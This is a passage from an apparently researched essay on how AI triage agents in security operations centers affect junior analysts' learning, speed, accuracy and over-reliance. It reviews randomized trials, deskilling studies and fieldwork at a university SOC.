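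The researchers built this method to measure whether small changes in a SOC's configuration affect its performance, so the experiment doesn't show that students learned more. But the method is well suited to training. One injected attack a week would give a junior analyst about 50 a year with a prompt and definite result, compared with the two or three real ones a year at the Illinois center. The trainer has to check why each attack was missed, because an analyst can't report one that the SOC's tools never detected.

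Medicine offers a precedent for teaching experts' hidden knowledge directly. Kahneman and Klein describe how researchers interviewed the neonatal nurses about specific cases until they had identified the signs the nurses used to recognize sick babies, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The researchers confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a course for beginners, which spread widely through the profession. A SOC could interview its best analysts in the same way, but it would have to repeat the interviews regularly because attackers change their behavior.

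Bainbridge points out that trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, but they can teach general strategies and give people practice at solving unfamiliar problems. Teaching procedures alone isn't enough, and Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

### Working a case before seeing the AI's answer

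Bainbridge suggested that industrial operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. The equivalent in a SOC is to hide the agent's report on some alerts until the junior analyst has written down a verdict and reasons. The junior then gets immediate feedback by comparing their verdict with the report, and a senior analyst can settle any disagreement. If five alerts a shift took 20 minutes each, the exercise would use 100 minutes, or about a fifth of an eight-hour day.

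Doing this for every alert would defeat the purpose of the tool. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added work. The agent's answer is also only a second opinion, so when the agent and the junior are both wrong, they will agree and the junior will come away more confident. Mixing in some simulated attacks would help with that.

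Trainers could also plant false AI reports in the live queue to keep reviewers alert, but it seems safer to use planted errors in exercises that everyone knows about. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting the system, though a little distrust may be healthy in a SOC.

### Supervised validation and new roles

Another approach is to have junior analysts check the AI's work and a senior analyst review their checks. CyberProof, a company that monitors its customers' networks, has largely reorganized its staff around AI agents. Doron Davidson, who runs it, says in Help Net Security's *Building a SOC team that stays means giving analysts a career path* (2026) that a SOC organized this way replaces the three tiers with two roles, security operator and security expert. People review about 10% of the agents' investigations.

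How a company picks that 10% matters a great deal for training. If analysts see only the cases where the agent is unsure, they never see its confident mistakes, and they lose touch with ordinary activity. Reviewing a random sample of closed cases would expose junior analysts to both. It would also let the company estimate how often the agent is wrong, and provide some of the feedback that manual triage has always lacked.

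Davidson reports no departures for 18 months in the reorganized SOC, compared with attrition of 8% to 16% in CyberProof's traditional SOCs. How significant this is depends on the size of the team. If 12% of staff normally leave each year, a team of ten has about a one-in-seven chance of losing nobody in 18 months (0.88¹⁵ ≈ 0.15), while a team of forty has a chance below one in a thousand. Swimlane's satisfaction figures also suggest that people who stay are not necessarily learning. Davidson expects that agents may resolve nearly 99.9% of cases on their own in 2027, which would leave very few to learn from.

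### Rotations, mentors and who pays

SANS recommends that employers prepare beginners to work alongside AI through structured mentorships and job rotations. CyberProof offers its analysts in traditional SOCs routes into threat hunting, writing detection rules, investigating break-ins and consulting. Rotation especially helps analysts who close alerts, because spending a few weeks with the people who investigate real break-ins shows them what the missed ones looked like. The drug company Bayer has gone further and replaced its hierarchy with a skills-based organization across 90,000 employees. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has trained more than 22,000 people since 2020.

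These are real commitments, but the results employers have published are mostly numbers of people trained or retained. None shows that analysts trained this way catch more attacks or AI mistakes than those who learned by working the alert queue.

Time and money are the more immediate obstacles. In the SANS survey, 60% of respondents named lack of time due to workload as their greatest barrier to training, and only 24% of organizations had well-defined, clearly communicated career paths. Garicano suggests that competitors could share training costs through industry consortiums, or that governments could pay part of them. Singapore's SkillsFuture program, for example, refunds up to 90% of wage costs when companies provide certified training. Employers could also recover the cost by asking trainees to accept lower pay for a time afterwards, although that shifts the cost to people at the start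 of their careers.

Kellogg Insight reports that Rayo would rather have universities train students to be immediately worth more than the AI. The university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied already does something like this. Students compete hard for its tier 1 jobs and leave with one or two years of experience on a real network, so their next employer doesn't have to pay for the slow early months. Some of what they learn about normal activity on a campus network won't carry over to a bank, but the habit of learning what is normal should.

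## Experiments on speed, accuracy and learning

A student who triages alerts by hand for two years learns some skills they can use at their next job. It is less clear what they would learn from two years of reading an AI agent's reports. They might close more alerts and make fewer mistakes with the agent's help, but have little idea where to look when it is unavailable.

Researchers can measure how well people work with AI (assisted performance) or how well they work without it afterwards (retained skill). Assisted performance can rise while retained skill stays flat or falls. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes earlier research in which AI helped consultants without technical training do data science. The researchers called the AI an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost the extra ability when they no longer had access to the AI.

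Experiments on security staff have mostly measured how well they perform while using AI. The better evidence on whether people retain their skills comes from studies of programmers and doctors, whose work only partly resembles a SOC analyst's.

### Faster investigations

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, tested Dropzone AI's agent in July and August 2025. The Alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience in SOC work and incident response to use the agent or work by hand.

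Everyone investigated the same two simulated tier 2 alerts. One concerned unauthorized access to files in Amazon's cloud storage. The other was a series of failed logins to a Microsoft service, which suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. The manual group used Amazon GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

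| Result | File access alert | Failed login alert |
|---|---|---|
| Speed gain with AI | 45% | 61% |
| Accuracy gain with AI, in the Alliance's release | 22% | 29% |
| Accuracy with AI, in Virtualization Review | 97% | 85% |
| Accuracy by hand, in Virtualization Review | 86% | 81% |

The reported accuracy gains of 22% and 29% don't match the accuracy scores. A rise from 86% to 97% is a gain of 13%, and a rise from 81% to 85% is a gain of 5%. *Beyond the Hype*, the vendor Dropzone AI's page about the study, may explain the difference, because it describes the 22–29% as accuracy "in identifying required actions". The Alliance may have scored the verdict on each alert separately from the recommended response. But elsewhere Dropzone AI writes that AI users were 22–29% more likely to reach the correct conclusion, which seems to refer to the verdict.

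The gains in accuracy are much smaller than the gains in speed, and less convincing. If each group had 74 people and the percentages are shares of people who got the alert right, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points for the file access alert and 12 for the failed logins. That would make the 11-point gap on file access only just larger than chance would explain, and the 4-point gap on the logins could easily be due to chance.

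The scoring compared participants' answers with ideal responses prepared by experts and gave up to seven points for completing the key steps of the investigation. From one alert to the other, completeness scores fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the AI group. The manual group's reports became 20–27% shorter, while the AI group's stayed the same length or grew slightly. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) presents this as AI helping analysts to keep up quality "even under fatigue". However, two alerts are little work to cause fatigue, and one may have been harder than the other. Report length is also a poor measure of stamina when AI can supply the text.

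Dropzone AI's part in the study is another reason for caution. The press release presents the report as the work of both organizations, but states that Dropzone AI, a corporate member of the Alliance, supported the project without influencing the content, and that the Alliance's researchers analyzed the data. It doesn't specify who chose the alerts, which matters because an agent may handle some kinds much better than others. Dropzone AI's advertising is less careful than the research. It claims that 94% of "skeptical" analysts became advocates of AI, but by the company's own account, participants' attitude to AI already averaged 8.6 out of 10 before the trial.

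Neither the Alliance's release nor Dropzone AI's account mentions a case in which the agent was wrong. The study covered alerts that need a person to confirm a malicious finding, so the agent's conclusions were probably correct. A participant who copied them without reading the evidence could have scored as well as one who checked it. The release also gives no separate results for beginners, so it doesn't show whether they gained more from the agent than experienced analysts did.

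Participants in both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. Virtualization Review takes the similar ratings as a sign that the AI users weren't relying on the tool too much, but people who trust a tool completely may be no more confident than people who trust themselves. The manual group was about as confident as the AI group despite getting 14% to 19% of its answers wrong, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy even without AI.

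To find out what the analyst adds, researchers would need to compare the agent alone with the agent and analyst together. The Alliance's trial had no agent-only group. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), Kramer, Rosique and colleagues used 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents to test whether a language model could write a good summary at the close of an investigation by itself, and whether it could help an analyst write one.

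### When the AI is wrong

In a 2026 SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 63% reported significant shortcomings in AI used to detect or respond to threats, according to Help Net Security's *Best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026). The problems included confident but wrong output. Few experiments have tested how analysts react to such output, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* states that there is scant evidence on how signals such as confidence scores affect decisions to escalate.

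The most direct test comes from Microsoft, which published randomized trials of its chat assistant for security staff in 2024 and later tested an agent. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 outside security analysts judged emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, which means trying to trick people into giving up a password or opening harmful software. Of these analysts, 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, 52 worked without AI, and 59 received the emails in the order the agent had chosen but didn't know that AI was involved.

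The agent had been right about all 93 emails in the original collection, so Bono had to introduce mistakes. For some malicious emails, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and swapped in an explanation that fit a harmless email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine one. Each analyst judged 25 emails, including one malicious email mislabeled as harmless and one harmless email mislabeled as malicious.

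| Agent's verdict | Truth | Analysts with AI who reached the same verdict | Analysts without AI who reached the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious | Malicious | 46% | 17% |

The last row shows the most dangerous mistakes. Almost half of the analysts who saw the wrong verdict let the malicious email through (about 26 of 56), compared with about one in six who worked without AI (about 9 of 52). Each analyst saw only one such email. The 29-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the effect is still clear. The gap suggests that the wrong verdict misled about a third of the analysts who would otherwise have caught the email (29 / 83 ≈ 0.35).

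In Swimlane's survey, 92% of respondents trusted themselves to spot a bad recommendation, but 46% of Bono's AI users were wrong about this email. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different people. If 92% of Bono's AI users had been as confident, at least 38% would have been both confident and wrong (92 + 46 − 100).

The trial may have made the mistakes unusually hard to catch. Bono made sure no detail in the false explanation obviously contradicted the email, and the analysts' pay depended partly on speed. They had a folder of evidence for each email, including screenshots and a list of links, but they couldn't phone the recipient or search the company's logs.

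In other ways, the trial made the agent's mistakes easier to catch. Bono told the analysts that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, or one of the 20 that each analyst saw. They also earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for correctly clearing a harmless email. Analysts in a working SOC may see far fewer mistakes among far more alerts, and it is hard to keep looking carefully for something that almost never appears. So if an agent makes fewer mistakes, its users could catch a smaller share of them.

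Analysts with AI spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 minutes for those without. They were also no more likely than the others to judge a harmless email malicious when the agent had flagged it. They seem to have treated a "malicious" verdict as a reason to investigate and a "not malicious" verdict as a reason to move on. Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's malicious verdicts without checking, which is true, but the more dangerous mistakes are in its "not malicious" verdicts.

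Bono proposes not showing people the emails that the agent clears, which is how the product already works. Bono considers the benefit of reviewing them minimal because people mostly agree with the agent. Based on the trial's figures, however, the benefit depends on how good the agent is. If 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80, analysts who review only those will confirm about 70 (80 × 0.88). If they also review the emails that the agent cleared, they will catch about 11 of the remaining 20 (20 × 0.54), for a total of 81. If they were as alert as analysts without AI, they would catch about 17 of the 20 (20 × 0.83), for a total of 87.

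Those 11 extra catches took a lot of time. Of the 50 minutes that AI users spent on the queue, about 37 went to cleared emails. With an agent that flagged 98 of the 100, reviewing the emails it cleared would catch only one more, and few employers would pay for that. But if a SOC hides every cleared case, junior analysts won't see the harmless activity from which they learn what is normal.

The same choice explains most of the trial's headline result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent cleared, and 17% from its verdicts and explanations. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain fell to about 3.1 times. The gain is large in both cases, but it doesn't show that the analysts got better at examining emails.

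Analysts with less than a year's experience caught a larger share of malicious emails than their colleagues, by 8 or 9 percentage points. Bono thinks this is because junior staff handle more reported phishing in their daily work. If so, recent practice matters more for this task than years in the profession, and senior analysts who leave triage to an agent may get worse at it. The juniors may also have been more inclined to label any email malicious, which would raise their catch rate even if they were no better at telling malicious emails from safe ones.

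### Learning a new skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin tested what people know once they no longer have AI to help them. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could read their code and write a full solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

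The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the research. AI users were about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was in debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Debugging is the skill most like checking an AI agent's report, since both involve finding mistakes in work done by someone or something else.

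People without AI probably learned more about debugging because they made more mistakes. They made a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for AI users. Some of those errors arose from how Trio works, so the programmers had to understand Trio before they could continue. But 4 of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the second task, while everyone with AI did.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

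| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed the work to AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
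| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 AI users in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. So half of the AI users seem to have learned as much as they would have without AI, and the rest about half as much.

However, the people who learned well with AI took 22 to 24 minutes, about as long as people without it. The only clearly faster group had AI write everything and did badly on the quiz. A manager who introduces AI to save time and also expects juniors to learn from it may be asking them to use it in two different ways.

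This breakdown is weaker evidence than the main result because the programmers chose how to use the AI and some of the groups are tiny. People who ask good questions may learn more with any tool. An experiment would have to assign people to ask for explanations to show that asking helps. The mathematics experiment that Tsipursky describes came closer to this because it compared a guided tutor with an unrestricted chatbot.

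Both groups said they had enjoyed the task, although the AI users learned much less. This is a limited parallel to the Swimlane survey, in which the two skill groups reported similar satisfaction. The AI users rated their learning lower, and some commented that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. People may therefore notice lost learning better than one might fear, but these participants gave their ratings after a quiz that had just shown them what they didn't know.

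The results apply partly to SOC work. A junior analyst who accepts an agent's report on the Monroe and Denver login is acting much like a programmer who pastes in the AI's code. One who reads the report and asks why a VPN would produce two locations is closer to the top row of the table. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from agents than from chat assistants, because an agent's user doesn't even have to write a question. The assistant in the study ran on GPT-4o, and the much stronger models of 2026 make it even easier to hand over a whole task.

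However, the study covered about an hour of learning, while an analyst sees similar alerts for months. Someone who learns half as much from each case but sees four times as many could still learn more overall. The participants were working programmers, most with at least four years' experience, and they didn't need to know Trio for their jobs. A junior analyst who expects to handle alerts alone on a night shift has a stronger reason to concentrate.

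### Keeping an old skill

Experienced analysts already have the skills that beginners need, but those skills may fade. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

The research review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers that introduced AI software. The study measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations without AI. They found one in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

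The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or patients to AI. The patients examined without AI may have differed before and after its introduction, or the detection rate may have changed with the season. The original paper's conclusion, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, is only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

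| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did clearly better while they had AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, these doctors' results afterwards were almost the same as before, so AI had no clear effect, good or bad, on the skill they retained.

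The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were using AI for some examinations but not others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after people return to working unaided. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a loss. Its margins of error allow for a drop of about five percentage points in either group, close to the six-point drop in Poland.

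The Norwegian beginners' results are particularly hard to interpret. Their examinations before and after AI were about 17 months apart on average, and the beginners might have improved over that time anyway. Flat results could therefore mean that AI had no effect or that it held back this improvement. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 examinations, so the beginners may have had little improvement to lose. A comparison group that never used AI would have shown whether AI held them back.

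Some SOC analysts are in the same position as the Polish doctors. When a quota limits how many alerts an agent can investigate, as with Google's, analysts triage the rest by hand between reviews of the agent's reports. They could become less attentive to these alerts, which no software has investigated. But spotting a growth on video depends on quick perception, whereas most of an alert investigation consists of searches that an analyst can repeat or ask a colleague to check. The colonoscopy studies are therefore more relevant when an analyst glances at an alert to decide whether it deserves attention than during the investigation that follows.

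### A trial with new analysts

No published experiment seems to have tested whether beginners in a SOC learn less when AI does the triage. Banstola and colleagues' trial of the university SOC's agent didn't test this because it included only experienced analysts, who could decide when to use the agent.

A proper test would recruit people starting their first SOC job and randomly assign them to triage alerts by hand or with an AI agent for about six months. A third group could record their own verdicts before seeing the agent's. All the trainees would then investigate the same cases without AI, including simulated attacks with known answers. They would also review a set of AI reports, some of them wrong, because most will work with AI later. Repeating both tests several months later would show whether any difference lasted.

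The number of trainees needed depends on the size of the effect. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the gap between the groups was 0.74 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread). For an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.74² ≈ 29 people.

If the gap were half as large, each group would need about 115 people. The university SOC has 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, so even the smaller two-group version would require several SOCs like it. That would be difficult to organize, but a large company that monitors other firms' networks and hires many beginners each year could do it.

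The manual group would also have to avoid using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so even after explicit warnings, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens. The rule would be much harder to enforce for six months than for an hour. Whoever ran the longer study would also need to test trainees who quit, or at least report how many left each group, since the weakest or unhappiest might leave first.

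Both tests matter to employers because their results could differ. If the trainees who used AI did as well as the others on both, there would be little reason to keep manual triage for training. If they did worse without AI but were just as good at catching its mistakes, the loss would matter mainly during outages and on alerts that the agent didn't cover. If they were also worse at catching its mistakes, a SOC that trained its staff this way would be relying on analysts who were less able to supervise the AI.

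## Fieldwork and interviews in working security centers

Nobody has run that trial, but several groups of researchers have watched analysts use AI in working SOCs or interviewed them about it. The most detailed record is from the university SOC, where Banstola and colleagues kept every report their AI agent drafted and compared it with the report the analyst filed.

### Drafts that analysts reused

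The two researchers first used the agent on their own tickets. In the last four of their 14 months at the SOC, they offered it to other analysts, who decided ticket by ticket whether to use it. Between 29 April and 31 July 2026, six analysts ran 108 tickets through the agent. Three of them handled 100 of these, so the results mostly describe how those three analysts used it.

On 98 of the 108 tickets (91%), the analyst's final report included text from the agent's draft. Analysts filed the text essentially unchanged on 35 tickets, used part of it on 63 and wrote their own report on 10. They most often kept nearly all of a draft, replaced most of it when they didn't like it, and seldom edited it line by line.

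Reuse on this scale shows that the drafts reduced how much analysts had to write. It is weaker evidence that the drafts were correct, because analysts read the agent's conclusion before reaching their own, and nobody investigated the same alerts independently.

### Evidence that takes seconds to check

In the first four weeks, analysts used the agent on about 1% of the SOC's tickets. The early drafts described the result of each lookup in words, for example that a reputation service had flagged an address. The descriptions were correct, but analysts didn't accept them, and one insisted on repeating the queries by hand. At the end of May, the researchers changed the agent so that whenever it looked something up, ordinary browser software opened the same page and attached a screenshot to the draft. In the last four weeks on record, analysts used the agent on 48% of tickets.

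Banstola and colleagues conclude that adoption depended on verifiability, meaning that an analyst could confirm a claim without redoing the work. A language model can convincingly describe a lookup that never happened, so an analyst given only the text still has to check it. The model at the university could produce only text, so it couldn't have faked a screenshot of the reputation service's page.

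Suppose an analyst takes 15 minutes to handle an alert by hand and 3 minutes to read the agent's draft. The agent saves time only if checking the draft takes less than 12 minutes. Repeating every lookup could use up most of that, while looking at five screenshots takes perhaps one minute. An accurate agent can therefore be useless to an analyst who has to sign the report and cannot quickly verify the draft.

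The screenshots may also have helped by saving work, since analysts at this SOC always attached screenshots to their own reports. The study can't separate this effect from that of reassurance, because only three tickets date from before the change and the researchers kept adjusting the agent afterwards.

Analysts could also rewrite the agent's standing instructions, such as the order of its checks and the layout of its report. The median overlap in wording between the draft and the final report was 98% with the analysts' own instructions and 70% with the original ones. The most enthusiastic users were probably also the most likely to write their own instructions, which may explain some of the gap.

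A screenshot can prove that a page exists, but not that it is relevant to the case. One alert concerned a Windows computer that had contacted a website for looking up one's own public IP address, which some malware does. The alert linked to a known malware sample as background. The agent looked up that sample in a malware database and wrote its report as though the sample had been on the computer. A screenshot of the database entry would have been real but irrelevant, so an analyst had to understand what the alert was about to notice the mistake.

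### Conclusions that analysts changed

Each draft ended with a verdict and a recommended action. Analysts were much more willing to reuse the agent's evidence than to adopt its judgment. The counts below are calculated from the totals that Banstola and colleagues published.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
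| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The two verdicts matched on 72 tickets (67%), and analysts kept the recommendation on 74 (69%). The second figure overstates how often analysts accepted the agent's advice, because it includes 38 tickets that the agent considered benign and recommended doing nothing about, which left analysts nothing to remove. On the other 70, they deleted the recommended action about half the time (34 tickets).

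Analysts changed 36 verdicts and made 34 of them less severe, in many cases because of local knowledge. Fifteen of the 26 tickets they changed from uncertain to benign involved the same alert about a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use such tunnels, but so do students with hobby projects, and on a university network a student is the more likely explanation. The analysts knew this, but the agent had no tool for finding it out. Analysts pick up this kind of knowledge from manual triage.

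Analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts. The agent may well have been right every time, since real intrusions are rare. But almost half of the analysts in Bono's experiment missed a malicious email that the AI had cleared, and the university record can't show whether these analysts would have done better. Even if 1% of such verdicts were wrong, a run of 38 would contain no mistake about 68% of the time (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68).

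Banstola and colleagues found one outright invention in the 108 drafts, a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of the agent's lookups. The analyst discovered the problem by asking where the address had come from. The researchers take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, which is fair for that ticket, but a single case can't show how often analysts would catch such inventions. On 91 tickets, analysts sent the agent no message after the opening request.

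The analysts also had reason to be careful because the agent was a research project that they used at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues wonder whether trust would change if management formally approved the agent, because analysts might then reasonably assume that someone else had checked its reliability.

### Time saved, by the analysts' own estimates

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time they spent on a ticket. They could measure how long tickets took with the agent. The SOC's systems didn't record when analysts started work on other tickets, so the comparison relied on what analysts had said in interviews before the agent arrived.

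| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Earlier estimate for manual work | Later estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for a novel ticket | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one | 10 minutes a ticket |

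A3's median is about half the manual estimate, and A2's is a third below the middle of the estimated range. A5's figures show no clear saving. If A5's early estimate of 8 minutes to handle a routine ticket by hand was right, the agent can't have saved 10 minutes on one.

The measured times include interruptions, such as a second alert or the end of a shift, so the true time saving could be larger than the table shows. It could also be smaller, because analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked those it handled well. A saving of a third or more is plausible for A2 and A3, particularly because the Cloud Security Alliance's randomized trial also found large gains in speed. Applying the range to a whole SOC is less safe.

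A2 described using the saved time for "going more in depth on the ticket" and said the agent took over boring procedural work. Swimlane's respondents also reported doing less repetitive work, but here there are at least time records to go with the account. Near the end, A2 also said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", using the researchers' name for the agent. Someone who enjoys the work more and no longer does it by hand could be losing practice without minding. Nobody tested how well A2 could still work without the agent.

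### Six months of manual work first

Banstola and colleagues offered the agent only to analysts whom the SOC's managers judged experienced, to reduce the risk of someone missing an error in a draft. As a result, the study provides very little information about how beginners learn with AI, although the center also trains students and would have been a natural place to study this.

The "experienced" analysts who got access to the agent had all worked at the SOC for at least six months, and many for a year. At the students' 10 to 20 hours a week, six months is 260 to 520 hours, or roughly 7 to 13 full-time weeks. Many employers would still call someone with that much experience a junior. The study therefore offers some evidence that people can use an agent sensibly after a fairly short period of manual triage, but no evidence about people who start with the agent on their first day.

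The researchers' caution is also informative. They had built the agent and wanted colleagues to use it, yet they kept it from the newest ones. They may have been overcautious, but they knew the work and had relied on the agent's drafts in their own tier 1 shifts.

### Questions to a chat assistant

An agent gives its verdict unprompted, while a chat assistant mostly answers what people ask. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over the ten months from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked in Ireland and Canada at the SOCs of eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks, according to SC Media UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*.

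The most common use, at 31% of queries, was to understand, analyze or write commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. Attackers often make their commands hard to read, and an analyst would paste one in and ask what it did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, often in a few words such as "make this better". Code, scripts and search patterns accounted for 11%. Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, three-quarters had only two or three.

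Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and preferred to make the decision themselves. That is probably part of the explanation, but the setup also discouraged such questions. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the facts it needed to judge a case.

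Analysts could also get an opinion without asking for one. When they asked what a command did, GPT-4 often inferred its intent and pointed out suspicious behavior. An explanation such as "this command tries to log in without a password" gave an analyst most of what they needed to reach a verdict. The low share of requests for verdicts therefore doesn't show how much the answers influenced analysts. Singh and colleagues also had no data on whether investigations became faster or more accurate.

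Analysts at eSentire gathered the evidence and asked AI for help understanding it. By 2026, analysts at the university received the evidence, an interpretation and a verdict together, and had to decide whether to overrule them. Analysts made the final decision in both places, but those at the university did less of the reasoning behind it.

Some of the eSentire queries look like attempts to learn, including a few long conversations about the basics of machine learning or how login systems work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers, people who asked for explanations learned about as much as those without AI, so asking what a command does may be one of the better ways to use an assistant. But an analyst could ask about the same kind of command every week and never learn to read it. Singh and colleagues anonymized the queries and couldn't link them to analysts' experience. Apart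 from three interns, everyone in the study had three to five years in the field, so it too has almost no beginners.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

Interviews can cover more workplaces than fieldwork. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organizations for an average of 79 minutes each. They spoke to seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or heads of security, and three red teamers, who attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses. Each participant suggested uses for language models and placed them on a grid by helpfulness and feasibility. The researchers grouped the suggestions into 15 uses.

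Writing incident reports scored high on both scales. One engineer's SOC was still testing AI-written reports when the interview took place, and the engineer later told the researchers that it now used them regularly. Participants considered incident analysis valuable but much less feasible, mostly because the AI lacked information about the organization. One manager's AI kept flagging the nightly backups, since large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like data theft. The students' tunnels involved the same gap in local knowledge.

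Some employers were already using AI anyway. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees used it to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, the type that the manager's logins from Monroe and Denver triggered.

The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the earliest took place well before today's models. Participants' opinions about what AI can't do have probably aged worst. For example, they called decoding deliberately scrambled malicious code an "unsolvable problem" for language models, which is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants also complained that security products at their workplaces didn't share data and that their managers hadn't decided who would answer for an AI's mistake. These complaints should stay relevant longer, because a better model doesn't solve either problem.

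The title of the study comes from that security chief, who said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Analysts used to worry mainly about the hours they lost to false positives. Once AI closes alerts or recommends closing them, the greater fear is that it will dismiss a real attack and nobody will look again. In almost every interview, participants rated over-reliance highest among the five risks the researchers presented. One manager said that when the tool works well, a busy analyst could skip one review, then another, until the AI is making decisions that nobody knowingly delegated to it. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check its output.

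Most participants wanted AI to err on the side of raising false alarms. This reduces the risk of missing an attack but restores some of the work AI was supposed to remove. The university's agent erred in this direction, and analysts lowered its verdict in 34 of the 36 cases where they disagreed with it. They may have been right each time, but analysts who lower verdicts every day could start doing so out of habit, much as they already stop believing alerts that are nearly always false.

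### Newcomers and lost skills

Thurner and colleagues noticed a contradiction in participants' views on junior staff. Many thought language models helped juniors most, while some argued that only experts could reliably spot the models' errors. Participants also named lack of expertise as a cause of over-reliance on the models.

Both views can be right if they apply to different tasks. A newcomer who has never seen a particular device's logs gains more from an explanation than a senior analyst does, but is also more likely to accept a wrong verdict about what the logs mean. A SOC could therefore let beginners use AI to explain unfamiliar material but hide its verdicts until they have reached their own.

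Two participants described AI tools for training new staff. The security chief of the large company used one in India, where staff turnover was high. It writes lessons and test questions for different skill levels, and analysts earn badges for passing. The chief said onboarding was now much faster. An engineer elsewhere had set up a searchable knowledge base for junior analysts and liked that "the juniors ask the tool instead of us", which left senior staff more time for important work.

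The engineer's arrangement has a drawback that can't be measured in working hours. When a junior asks a colleague a question, the colleague may notice a deeper misunderstanding or mention a similar case from last year. If beginners learn largely from the experts around them, as in Ide's model, a tool that answers their questions could help them learn faster in their first weeks but more slowly over the next few years. It could equally free seniors to teach harder things. Neither participant offered test results, and both were describing other people's learning. All seven analysts in the study had at least two years' experience.

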